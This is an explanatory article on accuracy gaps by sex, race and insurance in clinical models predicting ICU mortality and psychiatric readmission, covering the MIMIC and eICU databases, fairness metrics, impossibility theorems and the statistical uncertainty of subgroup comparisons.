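# Bias in clinical deep-learning models: accuracy gaps by sex, race and ethnicity in predicting ICU mortality and psychiatric readmission

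## What do these models predict, and from what records?

Clinical prediction models are computer programs that use a patient's medical record to estimate how likely a later event is. Researchers build them from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. A model can perform well on average but worse for some groups, such as women or Black patients. This difference is called a performance gap, and it is often what researchers mean when they call a clinical model biased.

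Researchers have looked for bias in models that predict death in hospital after admission to an intensive care unit (ICU) and readmission within 30 days of discharge from a psychiatric ward. *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?* (Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi, 2019) compares a model's errors across race, gender and type of insurance for both outcomes. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method much older than deep learning. Later studies tested deep-learning models, which are neural networks with many layers.

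### The two tasks

A model that predicts ICU mortality uses data from the first 24 or 48 hours of a stay to estimate the probability that the patient will die before leaving the hospital. In the public databases used for most of this work, MIT marks whether the patient died during each hospitalization, so someone who dies at home a week after discharge counts as a survivor. The time limit matters because later records can reveal the outcome, as when a discharge summary describes the patient's death. Chen and colleagues left out discharge summaries and kept only ICU stays longer than 48 hours, 25,879 in all, so their results don't cover patients who died or recovered sooner.

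Intensive care has long had scores of this kind. APACHE IV, for example, applies logistic regression to physiological measurements, existing illnesses, treatments and the admission diagnosis, all from the first 24 hours. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) explains that hospitals can use APACHE IV predictions in bulk to benchmark their performance. For a single patient, a high score might prompt closer monitoring, an early review by a senior doctor, or a talk with the family about how far treatment should go. An estimate that is too low can deprive a patient of attention, and one that is too high could, in a bad case, hasten the end of treatment.

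A psychiatric readmission score is calculated near the end of a stay, when the team is planning discharge. A clinician who sees a high score might book an earlier outpatient appointment, arrange a phone call in the first week, or keep the patient a few days longer. Readmission is harder to interpret than death. Chen and colleagues point out that it may depend on housing and employment, which the data do not capture, and on what the hospital does after discharge. It measures use of care as well as illness, since a patient who relapses but does not return to the hospital looks the same in the data as one who recovers.

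### From record to flag

In a hypothetical case, doctors put a 71-year-old woman with pneumonia on a ventilator during her first night in intensive care. Her record from the first 48 hours contains vital signs, some laboratory results and a dozen notes.

Logistic regression on word counts is the simplest way to estimate her risk from that record. A program counts each word in her notes and multiplies the count by the word's rarity, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of all records to records containing the word. This weighting is called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). "Patient" occurs in practically every record, so its rarity is close to ln 1, or zero, and so is its weighted count. If "intubated" occurs three times in her notes and appears in one record out of ten, its value is 3 × ln 10, or about 6.9.

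The model has one weight for each word. With a weight of 0.13, "intubated" adds 0.9 to the patient's total. If "pressors" (drugs that raise blood pressure) adds another 0.7, "improving" subtracts 0.3, and every patient starts at −2.5, her total is −1.2. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^1.2), converts this into a risk of 23%. Chen and colleagues used the 5,000 most frequent words in each data set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful words to exactly zero.

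A hospital decides which patients to flag by setting a threshold for predicted risk. If the threshold is 20%, a patient with a 23% risk of dying gets a high-risk flag and perhaps a visit from a senior doctor. If it is 30%, she gets neither. With a low threshold, the hospital flags more of the patients who will die but also sends staff to many who would have lived, so the choice depends partly on how much staff time it can spare.

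A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, uses her vital signs and laboratory values instead. It processes the stay hour by hour, carrying forward a list of numbers called its memory. Each hour it computes new memory = f × old memory + i × new content, where f and i are "gates", values between 0 and 1 that depend on the latest measurements and the network's previous output. An f near 1 keeps most of the old memory, so six hours of falling blood pressure can affect the prediction more than a single low reading. A last step similar to logistic regression converts the network's final state into a risk.

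ICU data are irregular and incomplete. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (Khaled, Sabir and colleagues, 2025) notes that vital signs may arrive every minute, laboratory results hourly and notes daily, while some tests appear in fewer than 5% of patient encounters. Researchers commonly fill a gap with the last known value or add a marker that the value is missing. The marker can itself be informative, because doctors order tests when they are worried. *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset* (Barlas, 2025) cites work at two large Boston hospitals in which the ordering and timing of laboratory tests tracked survival more closely than the results did.

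BERT, which Google released in 2018, takes text as input like the word-count model, but it also uses word order and context. Its developers first trained it on a large body of general text by hiding words and having the network predict them. The trained network turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. BERT can therefore represent "no sign of sepsis" and "sign of sepsis" quite differently, even though their word counts are nearly the same. Researchers then add a small classifier and train it, often together with the rest of the network, on notes whose outcomes they know. The original BERT accepts at most 512 word pieces at a time, so they have to split long notes into chunks and combine the results.

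All three models learn from a training set of patients whose outcomes are known. A program adjusts each model's weights until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. A flexible model can fit quirks of those patients, so researchers measure accuracy on a test set of patients they held back. Chen and colleagues used 80% of their data for training and 20% for testing, and repeated this over 50 trials. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, used 60% of ICU admissions for training, 20% to compare candidate models, and 20% for the final test.

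Testing a model only on patients held back from training makes small groups harder to study. Chen and colleagues held back a fifth of their psychiatric notes, about 840, and then had to divide those by race.

### The databases

Most of the ICU studies use three public databases that MIT's Laboratory for Computational Physiology built with hospital and industry partners. All three omit names and real dates. Researchers get access after they complete a course on human-subjects research and sign a data use agreement.

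*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the oldest of the three databases still in wide use. MIMIC-III covers Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, from 2001 to 2012. The average hospital admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements, along with free-text notes.

MIMIC-IV continues the series at the same hospital. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli et al., 2023) describes admissions from 2008 to 2019, and version 3.1 of the database (Johnson, Bulgarelli et al., 2024) extends to 2022. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap from 2008 to 2012, and new identifiers prevent matching patients between them. A result that holds in both may therefore rest partly on the same people.

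eICU is independent of both. Pollard and colleagues drew it from hospitals that use a remote monitoring service run by the manufacturer Philips, and the Boston hospital is not among them. Only 19 of its 208 hospitals are teaching hospitals.

| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV | eICU | Psychiatric notes of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1 (Boston) | The same one | 208 (across the US) | 1 (New England) |
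| Years | 2001–2012 | 2008–2022 | 2014–2015 | 2011–2015 |
| Size | 53,423 adult ICU stays, 38,597 patients | 94,458 ICU stays, 65,366 patients | 200,859 stays, 139,367 patients | 4,214 notes, 3,202 patients |
| Female | 44.1% | 44.2% (to 2019) | 46.0% | Near parity |
| Died in hospital | 11.5% | 11.6% (to 2019) | 9.0% | Not applicable |
| Free-text notes | Yes, including progress notes | Discharge summaries and radiology reports | Removed | Yes |

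The notes available in each database (last row) limit what researchers can test. eICU has no free-text notes for language models to use. In MIMIC-IV, the discharge summaries are written too late for early prediction, so a study that needs doctors' and nurses' running notes has to use MIMIC-III, which covers a single hospital.

Women are a minority of intensive care patients in all three databases, though not of hospital patients generally. Brown University's *Dataset Demographics* page lists 191,984 women and girls among the 364,627 people in MIMIC-IV (53%), a total that includes emergency department patients.

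In eICU, 77.3% of stays belong to patients recorded as Caucasian, 10.6% to African American, 3.7% to Hispanic, 1.6% to Asian and 0.9% to Native American patients. The Native American share is 1,700 stays. If Native American patients died at the database's overall rate, about 150 of those stays ended in death, and a 20% test set would contain about 30 of the deaths. An accuracy figure based on 30 deaths is very uncertain, however large the whole database is.

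The patient tables in the two MIMIC papers give no breakdown by race, so the figures come from users of the data. *Write It Like You See It* (2022), a study of how clinical notes differ by race, *Write It Like You See It* (2022)

 counted 2,833 Black and 25,199 White patients in a MIMIC cohort that it limited to those two groups and that included newborns. For MIMIC-IV, Barlas cites an analysis that put White patients at 65.6%. Barlas adds that the various non-white groups make up a share of the hospital's admissions 45% to 75% lower than their share of the surrounding community. A model trained there has had few minority patients to draw on, even by the standards of its own city.

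Psychiatry has no comparable data set. The psychiatric notes that Chen and colleagues used are private, so other teams cannot rerun the analysis. Their ICU data set was also six times as large as the psychiatric one. Psychiatry relies more on written notes than intensive care does, so there is less other data to check the text against.

### How records assign patients to groups

Every comparison between groups depends on a few fields that someone filled in at admission, usually for administrative reasons. MIT's *patients table* page for MIMIC-IV defines the sex field as "the genotypical sex of the patient". Johnson and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on the same data, call it "administrative gender", which *Sex Trouble* (2022) explains as sex or gender recorded for purposes such as billing. The administrative description is more likely to be right. As Barlas remarks, it is implausible that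 every patient had a genetic test, and the entry could come from an identity document, a form or a clerk's impression. Such a field does not identify transgender or intersex patients.

Race and ethnicity are even less stable. Staff enter them again at each admission, and MIT warns MIMIC-III users that a patient's recorded ethnicity occasionally changes between stays. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) uses each patient's most frequent entry when entries in MIMIC-IV conflict. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) describes the field as self-reported race, but Barlas found little about it in the official documentation beyond the note that values may change.

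Researchers then merge categories in different ways. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019), which uses Stanford records, counts anyone of Hispanic ethnicity as Hispanic and uses recorded race for everyone else, so its Black group excludes Black Hispanic patients. Broad categories can also hide differences in risk score performance. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) divided 418,000 emergency visits among 26 finer groups and often found larger differences within a broad category such as "Asian" than between the broad categories.

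"Other" is the hardest label to interpret. In eICU, the category "Other/Unknown" covers 11,832 stays, more than the Hispanic category, and combines patients whose group was not listed with patients whose group was not recorded. Adu Bonsu also puts patients with no recorded group into "Unknown/Other". These two kinds of patients can be very different. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* reports elevated mortality among the few patients of unknown race, perhaps because the sickest arrivals cannot answer questions. "Other" on its own may be less mixed than it looks. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) cites a finding that 97% of people who ticked it for race in the 2000 US census also ticked Hispanic. Some hospital patients under "Other" may therefore belong with the Hispanic group, and a study that drops the category could lose them.

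The MIMIC admissions table records insurance, which hospitals need for billing, but not income. Chen and colleagues therefore used insurance, grouped as public, private or other, as a proxy for socioeconomic status. The proxy is rough because Medicaid covers people with low incomes, but Medicare covers nearly everyone over 65, regardless of income. Among ICU stays in the 2008–2019 release of MIMIC-IV, 45.2% were under Medicare and only 7.6% under Medicaid. If a study combines the two as "public", about six in seven of those stays are Medicare stays, and a gap between public and private patients may reflect age as much as poverty. The remaining 47.2% were labelled "Other", which at that time included private insurance; MIMIC-IV added separate categories for private, self-paying and uncharged patients only in 2024.

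## How is a performance gap between groups measured?

Researchers measure a performance gap by running the trained model on the test patients in each group and comparing the results. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, counted 63 fairness metrics, of which only 19 came from work on health care. Most build on a few basic quantities, but the same model can look biased on one metric and fair on another.

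### Missed deaths and false alarms

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 ICU patients, of whom 100 die. At the hospital's threshold, the model flags 50 of the patients who die and 45 of the 900 who survive. Its false negative rate (FNR) is 50 out of 100, or 50%, and its false positive rate (FPR) is 45 out of 900, or 5%. It makes 95 mistakes, so its error rate is 9.5%. Of the 95 patients it flags, 50 die, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 53%.

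| Measure | Calculation | Harm when one group does worse |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (zero-one loss) | Wrong predictions ÷ all patients | Unclear, because a missed death and a false alarm count the same |
| FNR | Missed deaths ÷ all deaths | Patients die without the attention a flag would have brought |
| FPR | False alarms ÷ all survivors | Unneeded interventions and, in a bad case, an early end to treatment |
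| PPV | Flagged patients who die ÷ all flagged patients | Staff learn to distrust flags for that group |
| Calibration | Observed death rate compared with predicted risk | Families hear the wrong odds, and patients land on the wrong side of a threshold |
| AUROC | Share of pairs, one patient who died and one who survived, in which the one who died had the higher score | The sickest patients are not first in line |

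For psychiatric readmission, a false negative is a patient who goes home without an early appointment and is readmitted within 30 days. A patient who is a false positive may spend extra days on a ward for no benefit.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a standard called equalized odds, which requires FNR and FPR to each be the same in every group. This means a patient's group must not affect the chance of being flagged, either among patients who die or among survivors. A weaker standard, equal opportunity, considers only patients who have the outcome, so it requires only equal FNR. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, list equal opportunity among the common criteria for risk models.

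A perfect model always meets equalized odds but can fail demographic parity, an older standard that requires the model to flag the same share of each group. If 10% of one group and 20% of another die, a perfect model flags 10% of the first and 20% of the second. Matos and colleagues prefer reporting both the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate to merging their gaps into one equalized-odds figure, because there is no settled way to combine them.

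Even a clear gap in FNR or FPR needs interpretation. In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested three widely used readmission models on 10.6 million discharges from general hospitals in Maryland and Florida. White patients had the higher FNR and Black patients the higher FPR. The Black patients also had more chronic illness and longer stays, and the researchers suspect that some of the "false alarms" were people who needed to return to hospital but did not. The gaps therefore may not mean that the models overlooked White patients who needed help and wasted resources on Black patients. If a hospital cut back Black patients' follow-up because of their high FPR, it would take care away from the sicker group.

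### How the base rate moves the error rate

The error rate is a weighted average of FNR and FPR. Let p be the base rate, here the share of a group that dies. The model misses a fraction FNR of these deaths, so missed deaths make up p × FNR of all patients. The other 1 − p survive, and false alarms make up (1 − p) × FPR of all patients. Adding the two gives

error rate = p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR.

With mortality of 10%, an FNR of 50% and an FPR of 5%, the error rate is 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 5% = 9.5%, as before. If the model has the same FNR and FPR in a second group, where 20% of patients die, its error rate there is 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 5% = 14%. The model satisfies equalized odds, but its error rate is about 47% higher in the second group. A researcher who looked only at error rates would report a bias against that group.

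The error rate rises with the base rate whenever FNR is larger than FPR, which is common when the outcome is rare and the threshold is high. Chen and colleagues' 2019 study used error rates, and in both of its tasks the insurance group with the higher base rate also had the higher error rate.

Equal error rates can also mislead. If both groups had an error rate of 9.5% and an FPR of 5%, the FNR would be 50% in the first group and 27.5% in the second. The error rate is also a poor measure of whether a model is useful. A model that flagged nobody would have an error rate of 10% in the first group, only half a percentage point higher than the model in this example, which finds half the deaths in that group. Matos and colleagues call gaps and ratios in overall accuracy inadvisable, partly because they do not separate false positives from false negatives.

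Reweighting the patients can show how much of a gap comes from the base rate. If each death in the first group counts 2.25 times, that group's mortality becomes 20% and its error rate 14%, so the gap disappears. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) developed a general version in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They compare each group with the whole test population, after weighting the population to match the group on the outcome, the recorded measurements or the risk score. They warn that the method can mislead when the model fits the data poorly. For example, matching on the measurements can hide errors that arose because the group had too few patients in the training data.

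### Why no model passes every test

The two groups have equal FNR and FPR, but their PPVs differ. In the first group, 50 of the 95 flagged patients die, a PPV of 53%. In the second, 100 of 140 do, a PPV of 71%. A doctor should therefore be more worried about a flagged patient from the second group, and a hospital might reasonably want a flag to indicate the same risk of death in both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed what happens if it does. Correctly flagged deaths make up p × (1 − FNR) of all patients, and false alarms make up (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of false alarms to correct flags is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for FPR gives

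FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If PPV and FNR are both 50% in each group, a group with 10% mortality has an FPR of 1/9 × 1 × 0.5 = 5.6%, and a group with 20% mortality has an FPR of 1/4 × 1 × 0.5 = 12.5%. Survivors in the second group are more than twice as likely to set off a false alarm, and no adjustment to the model can prevent this while PPV and FNR stay at 50% in both groups.

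So when base rates differ between two groups, a model cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR for both. The formula allows an exception if PPV is 100%, because then neither group has any false alarms. Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings could be true because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the White defendants.

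Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for predicted probabilities, without a threshold. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates: the scores are calibrated within each group, patients who die have the same average score in both groups, and so do patients who survive.

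In the proof, x is the average score of survivors, y is the average score of patients who die, and p is the group's mortality rate. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of deaths in the group, so (1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). If y is 40% in both groups, x must be 6.7% in the group with 10% mortality and 15% in the group with 20% mortality. With the same y, the two groups can have the same x only when y is 100% and x is zero, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Both results hold however the scores are assigned, including by human judgment.

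A hospital can still equalize FNR and FPR across groups if it gives up calibration. Which property it should give up depends on what a flag leads to. In a courtroom, a high-risk rating can bring a harsher penalty, so people wrongly rated high-risk have the strongest complaint. On a ward, a flag usually brings extra care, so a high FNR is more worrying.

Given these theorems, a gap in FNR does not by itself show that a model is badly built. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model, fitted to unlimited and representative data, generally has different error rates in groups whose patients differ. The theorems do not justify every gap, however, because they establish only that some imbalance must exist, and a badly built model can have a far larger one.

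### Why equal AUROC can hide missed deaths

Many studies report AUROC because it needs no threshold. With 100 deaths and 900 survivors, there are 90,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. An AUROC of 0.80 means the patient who died had the higher score in 72,000 of them, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC does not depend directly on the base rate, so it is easier to compare between groups than the error rate.

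However, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a model might give predicted risks of 60%, 45%, 35% and 15% to the four patients who die in one group. A second group has identical patients, but the model gives everyone half the risk, so the four who die have scores of 30%, 22.5%, 17.5% and 7.5%. The order within each group is the same, so the AUROC is too. With a threshold of 25%, the model misses one of the four deaths in the first group and three of the four in the second.

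A calibration check shows whether a model's predicted risks match actual outcomes for each demographic group. The simplest version sorts patients by predicted risk and compares each prediction with what happened. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of death for a set of patients. If 20% of the men and 30% of the women die, the model underestimates the women's risk. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* defines two figures that describe the kind of miscalibration. A calibration intercept below zero means the predictions are too high on average, and one above zero means they are too low. A calibration slope below 1 means they are too extreme, and one above 1 means they cluster too tightly around the average.

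Calibration is not sufficient either. A model that gave every patient in a group the group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. Matos and colleagues therefore recommend comparing AUROC between groups only alongside calibration, and showing a calibration plot for each group.

Some studies measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). The score also reflects how well the model separates patients who die from those who survive, and it depends on the base rate. A model that gives everyone the group's average risk, p, is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 when mortality is 10% and 0.16 when it is 20%. Wang and colleagues concluded from Brier scores that calibration was better for White patients, but these patients also had the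 lower readmission rate, which may explain part of the difference.

The Maryland data from the same study show equal AUROC with unequal misses. The researchers retrained a model from the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, and its AUROC was 0.74 for both Black and White patients. At the threshold they used, its FNR was 26% for Black patients and 31% for White patients, and its FPR was 35% and 31%, respectively.

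AUROC matters most when a hospital has a fixed number of slots, such as 20 follow-up calls a week, and gives them to the patients with the highest scores. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that groups in which prediction is harder tend to get less extreme scores. Few of their members reach the top of the list, even when the group's average predicted risk is correct.

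When care depends on a risk cutoff, FNR and FPR are informative only at a cutoff that someone would use. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* examines calibration and AUROC, and also FNR, FPR and PPV at a risk of 5%, a low cutoff that suits settings where missing a recurrence is very harmful. Matos and colleagues describe a study of ICU patients in MIMIC-IV that used a 50% cutoff for demonstration, but a hospital that would act at 20% learns little from an FNR measured at 50%.

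Net benefit uses the risk cutoff to weigh false alarms against correct flags. A hospital that acts at a risk of 20% accepts four false alarms for each death it correctly predicts, so a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a correct flag. Per 1,000 patients, the first group in the running example scores 50 − 45/4, or about 39, and the second scores 100 − 40/4, or 90. The second group gains more from the model despite its higher error rate. Matos and colleagues favor comparing net benefit across groups when there is a clear clinical reason for the cutoff, though they say this approach needs more testing.

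### Could the gap be chance?

Any rate measured on a test set is an estimate, and a different sample of patients would give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a simple rate, the interval extends roughly 1.96 × √[rate × (1 − rate)/n] on either side of the estimate. For the false negative rate (FNR), n is the number of deaths, which is much smaller than the number of patients.

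In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) predicted ICU deaths from MIMIC-III notes and held back a quarter of the patients for testing. Of the 832 Hispanic patients in their data, 10.3% died, or about 86 patients, with about 21 of those deaths in the test set. If a model missed half of the deaths in the test set, the 95% confidence interval for its false negative rate (FNR) would run from 29% to 71%. For the 18,377 White patients, with about 616 deaths in the test set, it would run from 46% to 54%. A gap in FNR between these two groups would have to reach about 22 percentage points to be statistically significant.

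FPR can be estimated more precisely than FNR. The same test set would hold about 187 Hispanic survivors, and an FPR of 5% among them would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. The error rate is also more precise than FNR because it includes both survivors and deaths. This may help explain why Chen and colleagues (2018) found significant differences in error rate among five ethnic groups, while the confidence intervals for FNR overlapped for all except Asian patients.

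Two groups can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. For example, if the error rate is 10% in one group and 12% in another, each with a margin of error of 1.2 points, the intervals overlap. But the margin of error for the 2-point difference is only 1.7 points, because independent sampling errors partly cancel, so the difference is significant. A z-test checks this directly by dividing the difference by its standard error. A result above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

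AUROC and the calibration slope have no such simple formula, so researchers often use bootstrapping. A program randomly draws a sample as large as the test set, putting each patient back before the next draw, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The program calculates the gap in this sample and repeats the procedure, perhaps 1,000 times. The range of the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. When some people have several hospital stays, the program should draw people instead of stays, because one person's stays resemble each other.

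Bootstrapping the test set does not account for how the model's errors would change if it were trained on different patients. Researchers can capture some of this uncertainty by retraining the model on many random splits of the data. But the splits share most of their patients, so treating 50 splits as 50 independent studies will produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

Comparing several groups raises the risk of a false finding. Five ethnic groups make ten pairs. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Tukey's range test keeps this risk at 5% for the whole set by judging every pair against the gap that chance alone would produce between the highest and lowest of all the groups. In 2018, Chen and colleagues first ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether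 all five groups could share the same average, and then used Tukey's test to find which pairs differed. The correction covers only the comparisons in that set, so also testing sex, insurance and three more measures would add to the risk of a false finding.

In very large data sets, even tiny gaps become statistically significant. Wang and colleagues analyzed millions of discharges and found that a 2-point gap in error rate was significant at the 0.1% level. Deciding whether such a gap matters to patients requires clinical judgment.

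### Running out of deaths to count

The shortage of deaths is much worse in intersectional subgroups. About 21 Hispanic patients died in the 2018 test set. If half were women, splitting those ten or so evenly among public, private and other insurance would leave three or four deaths in each subgroup. With four deaths, FNR can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so one patient changes it by 25 percentage points.

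Combining attributes also increases the number of comparisons. Five ethnic groups, two sexes and three types of insurance make 30 subgroups and 435 pairs. Correcting for that many comparisons makes a real gap even less likely to reach statistical significance. Matos and colleagues note that intersectional subgroups are often too small even in large data sets, and that fairness studies rarely report confidence intervals.

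Some researchers avoid pairwise tests by reporting only the subgroup with the worst result. Chance strongly affects that result when subgroups are small. If a model's true false negative rate (FNR) is 50% in every subgroup, a subgroup with four deaths has a one in 16 chance of showing an FNR of 100%. Among 30 such subgroups, we would expect about two to show it by chance.

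## What did the 2019 study of both tasks find?

In 2018, Irene Chen and colleagues predicted ICU deaths from clinical notes and found that their model made more errors in some ethnic groups than in others. A year later, Chen, Peter Szolovits and Marzyeh Ghassemi studied the same ICU patients again. They compared errors by sex and insurance, and added a second task, predicting psychiatric readmission. In the ICU, their model was significantly less accurate for women and for publicly insured patients. In psychiatry, accuracy differed significantly only by insurance, and predictions were worse for privately insured patients.

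### The two models

Chen and colleagues built both models the same way, as logistic regressions on the counts of 5,000 words, so that they could compare the results. The ICU model used 25,879 stays from MIMIC-III, and the psychiatric model used 4,214 notes on 3,202 patients. The researchers compared the groups' error rates over 50 random splits of each data set.

The ICU model had an AUROC of 0.84 using the notes alone, and only 0.85 when the researchers added each patient's age, race, sex and insurance. They point out that the notes already contain information about race, sex and insurance, so leaving out the demographic fields does not hide a patient's group from the model. They describe psychiatric readmission as significantly harder to predict but report no AUROC for it.

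### What the notes were about

Before measuring errors, the team checked whether the notes differed between groups. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that sorts the words in a collection of documents into topics. A program first assigns every word in every note to one of 50 topics at random. It then goes through the words one at a time and reassigns each, favoring topics that are already common in that note and topics in which that word is already common. After 1,500 passes, words that tend to occur in the same notes are mostly in the same topic. The topics have no names, so researchers read the most common words in each and choose a label such as "depression" or "pulmonary disease".

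Chen and colleagues calculated an "enrichment value" for each topic in each group. This value appears to be the topic's average share of the group's notes, so each of the 50 topics would have a value of 0.02 if all were equally common. Some of the differences by race in the ICU notes were large.

| ICU topic | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.036 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
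| Kidney problems | 0.022 | 0.061 | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Liver problems | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.017 |

Men's ICU notes had more about substance use than women's (0.027 versus 0.011), and women's had more about lung disease (0.026 versus 0.016). The researchers suggest that the lung disease figure may reflect the known underdiagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in women. The link is not obvious, because a missed diagnosis would normally leave fewer mentions in the notes, although untreated disease could bring more women into intensive care.

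Publicly insured ICU patients' notes had more about pacemakers (0.023 against 0.014) and dialysis (0.023 against 0.013) than privately insured patients' notes. They also had more about atrial fibrillation, though the article's value of 0.24 is probably a misprint for 0.024. Privately insured patients' notes had more about fractures, lymphoma and aneurysms. Pacemakers and atrial fibrillation occur mostly in old age, so those two differences are expected if "public" insurance includes Medicare.

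In the psychiatric data, White patients' notes had higher values for anxiety and chronic pain, while Black, Hispanic and Asian patients' notes had higher values for psychosis. Women's notes had more about treatment-resistant depression (0.025 versus 0.015), and men's had more about substance abuse (0.024 versus 0.015). Private insurance was associated with anxiety and depression, and public insurance with substance abuse.

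Chen and colleagues conclude that these patterns reflect known clinical findings. But notes record what clinicians thought and chose to write down, so a difference in topics can reflect how doctors diagnose a group as well as how ill its members are. The researchers also write that the differences in psychiatric topics align with women's higher error rate, but a difference between men's and women's notes is symmetric, so it can't predict which group will have more errors.

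### Which groups had more errors

The table gives the group with the highest error rate in each comparison.

| Compared by | ICU mortality | Psychiatric readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women; significant | Women; not significant |
| Insurance | Public; significant | Private; significant |
| Race or ethnicity | "Other"; significant (2018 study) | Black patients; not significant |

The ICU result by race comes from the 2018 study. Chen and colleagues include it in their 2019 article's closing list of significant differences, but their abstract reports ICU gaps only by sex and insurance.

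The text of the 2019 article describes the direction of the gaps more than their size. It describes the ICU error rate as "much higher" for publicly insured patients than for privately insured patients, and as higher for women than for men. It also doesn't separate missed deaths from false alarms, so the model may have missed more of the women who died or flagged more of the women who survived. A hospital would need to know which, because lowering the threshold for women would reduce missed deaths but increase false alarms.

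The measure itself is a little unclear. Chen and colleagues describe it as an error rate, which requires a threshold, but they state no threshold and also mention a "generalized" zero-one loss, which doesn't need one. If they used their software's default setting, the model predicted death only when the estimated risk was above 50%, much higher than the level at which a doctor would start to worry.

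### ICU errors by race

For their 2018 comparison, Chen and colleagues used notes from the first 48 hours of the same 25,879 stays. They counted the 10,000 most frequent words, trained a logistic regression on half the data, and used a quarter to choose its settings and a quarter to test it. They left ethnicity out of the model, which had an AUROC of 0.81.

The researchers measured errors with the generalized zero-one loss, which is the average probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. For a patient given a 30% risk of death, the loss is 0.7 if the patient dies and 0.3 if the patient survives. In this cohort 13.8% of patients died, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 13.8% would have a loss of 2 × 0.138 × 0.862, or about 0.24. In the lecture slides *Machine Learning for Equitable Healthcare*, Chen (2021) plots the five groups' losses on an axis marked from 0.16 to 0.22, so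 the gap between the groups with the lowest and highest losses was probably no more than about six percentage points.

Patients recorded as "Other" had the highest loss, and Hispanic patients had the lowest. Although White patients made up 71% of the data, predictions were more accurate for some smaller groups than for White patients and less accurate for others.

The worst result was for the group with the vaguest label, "Other", which contained 3,761 patients, slightly more than the Asian, Black and Hispanic groups combined. If many of these patients had no recorded ethnicity, the largest racial gap in the study is partly a gap between patients with complete and incomplete records.

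Chen and colleagues also calculated error rates by illness, weighting each patient by how much of their notes concerned a given topic. For a cancer topic, the error rate was 12.3% for Hispanic patients, 18.5% for White patients, 21.6% for Asian patients, 25.4% for Black patients and 30.2% for "Other". The order was different for a lymphoma topic, where Hispanic patients had the highest rate, 34.9%, and Black patients the lowest, 13.6%. So a group can have the lowest error rate overall but the highest for one disease.

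These figures warrant caution because the researchers list only the five topics with the most variation between groups and the five with the least. The data set includes only 832 Hispanic patients, so few can have had lymphoma. The results for the "Other" group are more consistent, as it has the highest error rate in nine of the ten topics. Topic labels can also mislead. The researchers call one topic "cardiac patients", but its leading words include "carotid", "aneurysm", "vertebral" and "clip", which suggest surgery on the blood vessels of the neck and brain.

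### Do base rates explain the gaps?

In the 2019 data, publicly insured patients were more likely to die in the hospital, and privately insured patients were more likely to return to the psychiatric ward. A higher base rate usually raises the error rate, so base rates alone could explain why the error rate was higher for publicly insured patients in predicting mortality but higher for privately insured patients in predicting readmission.

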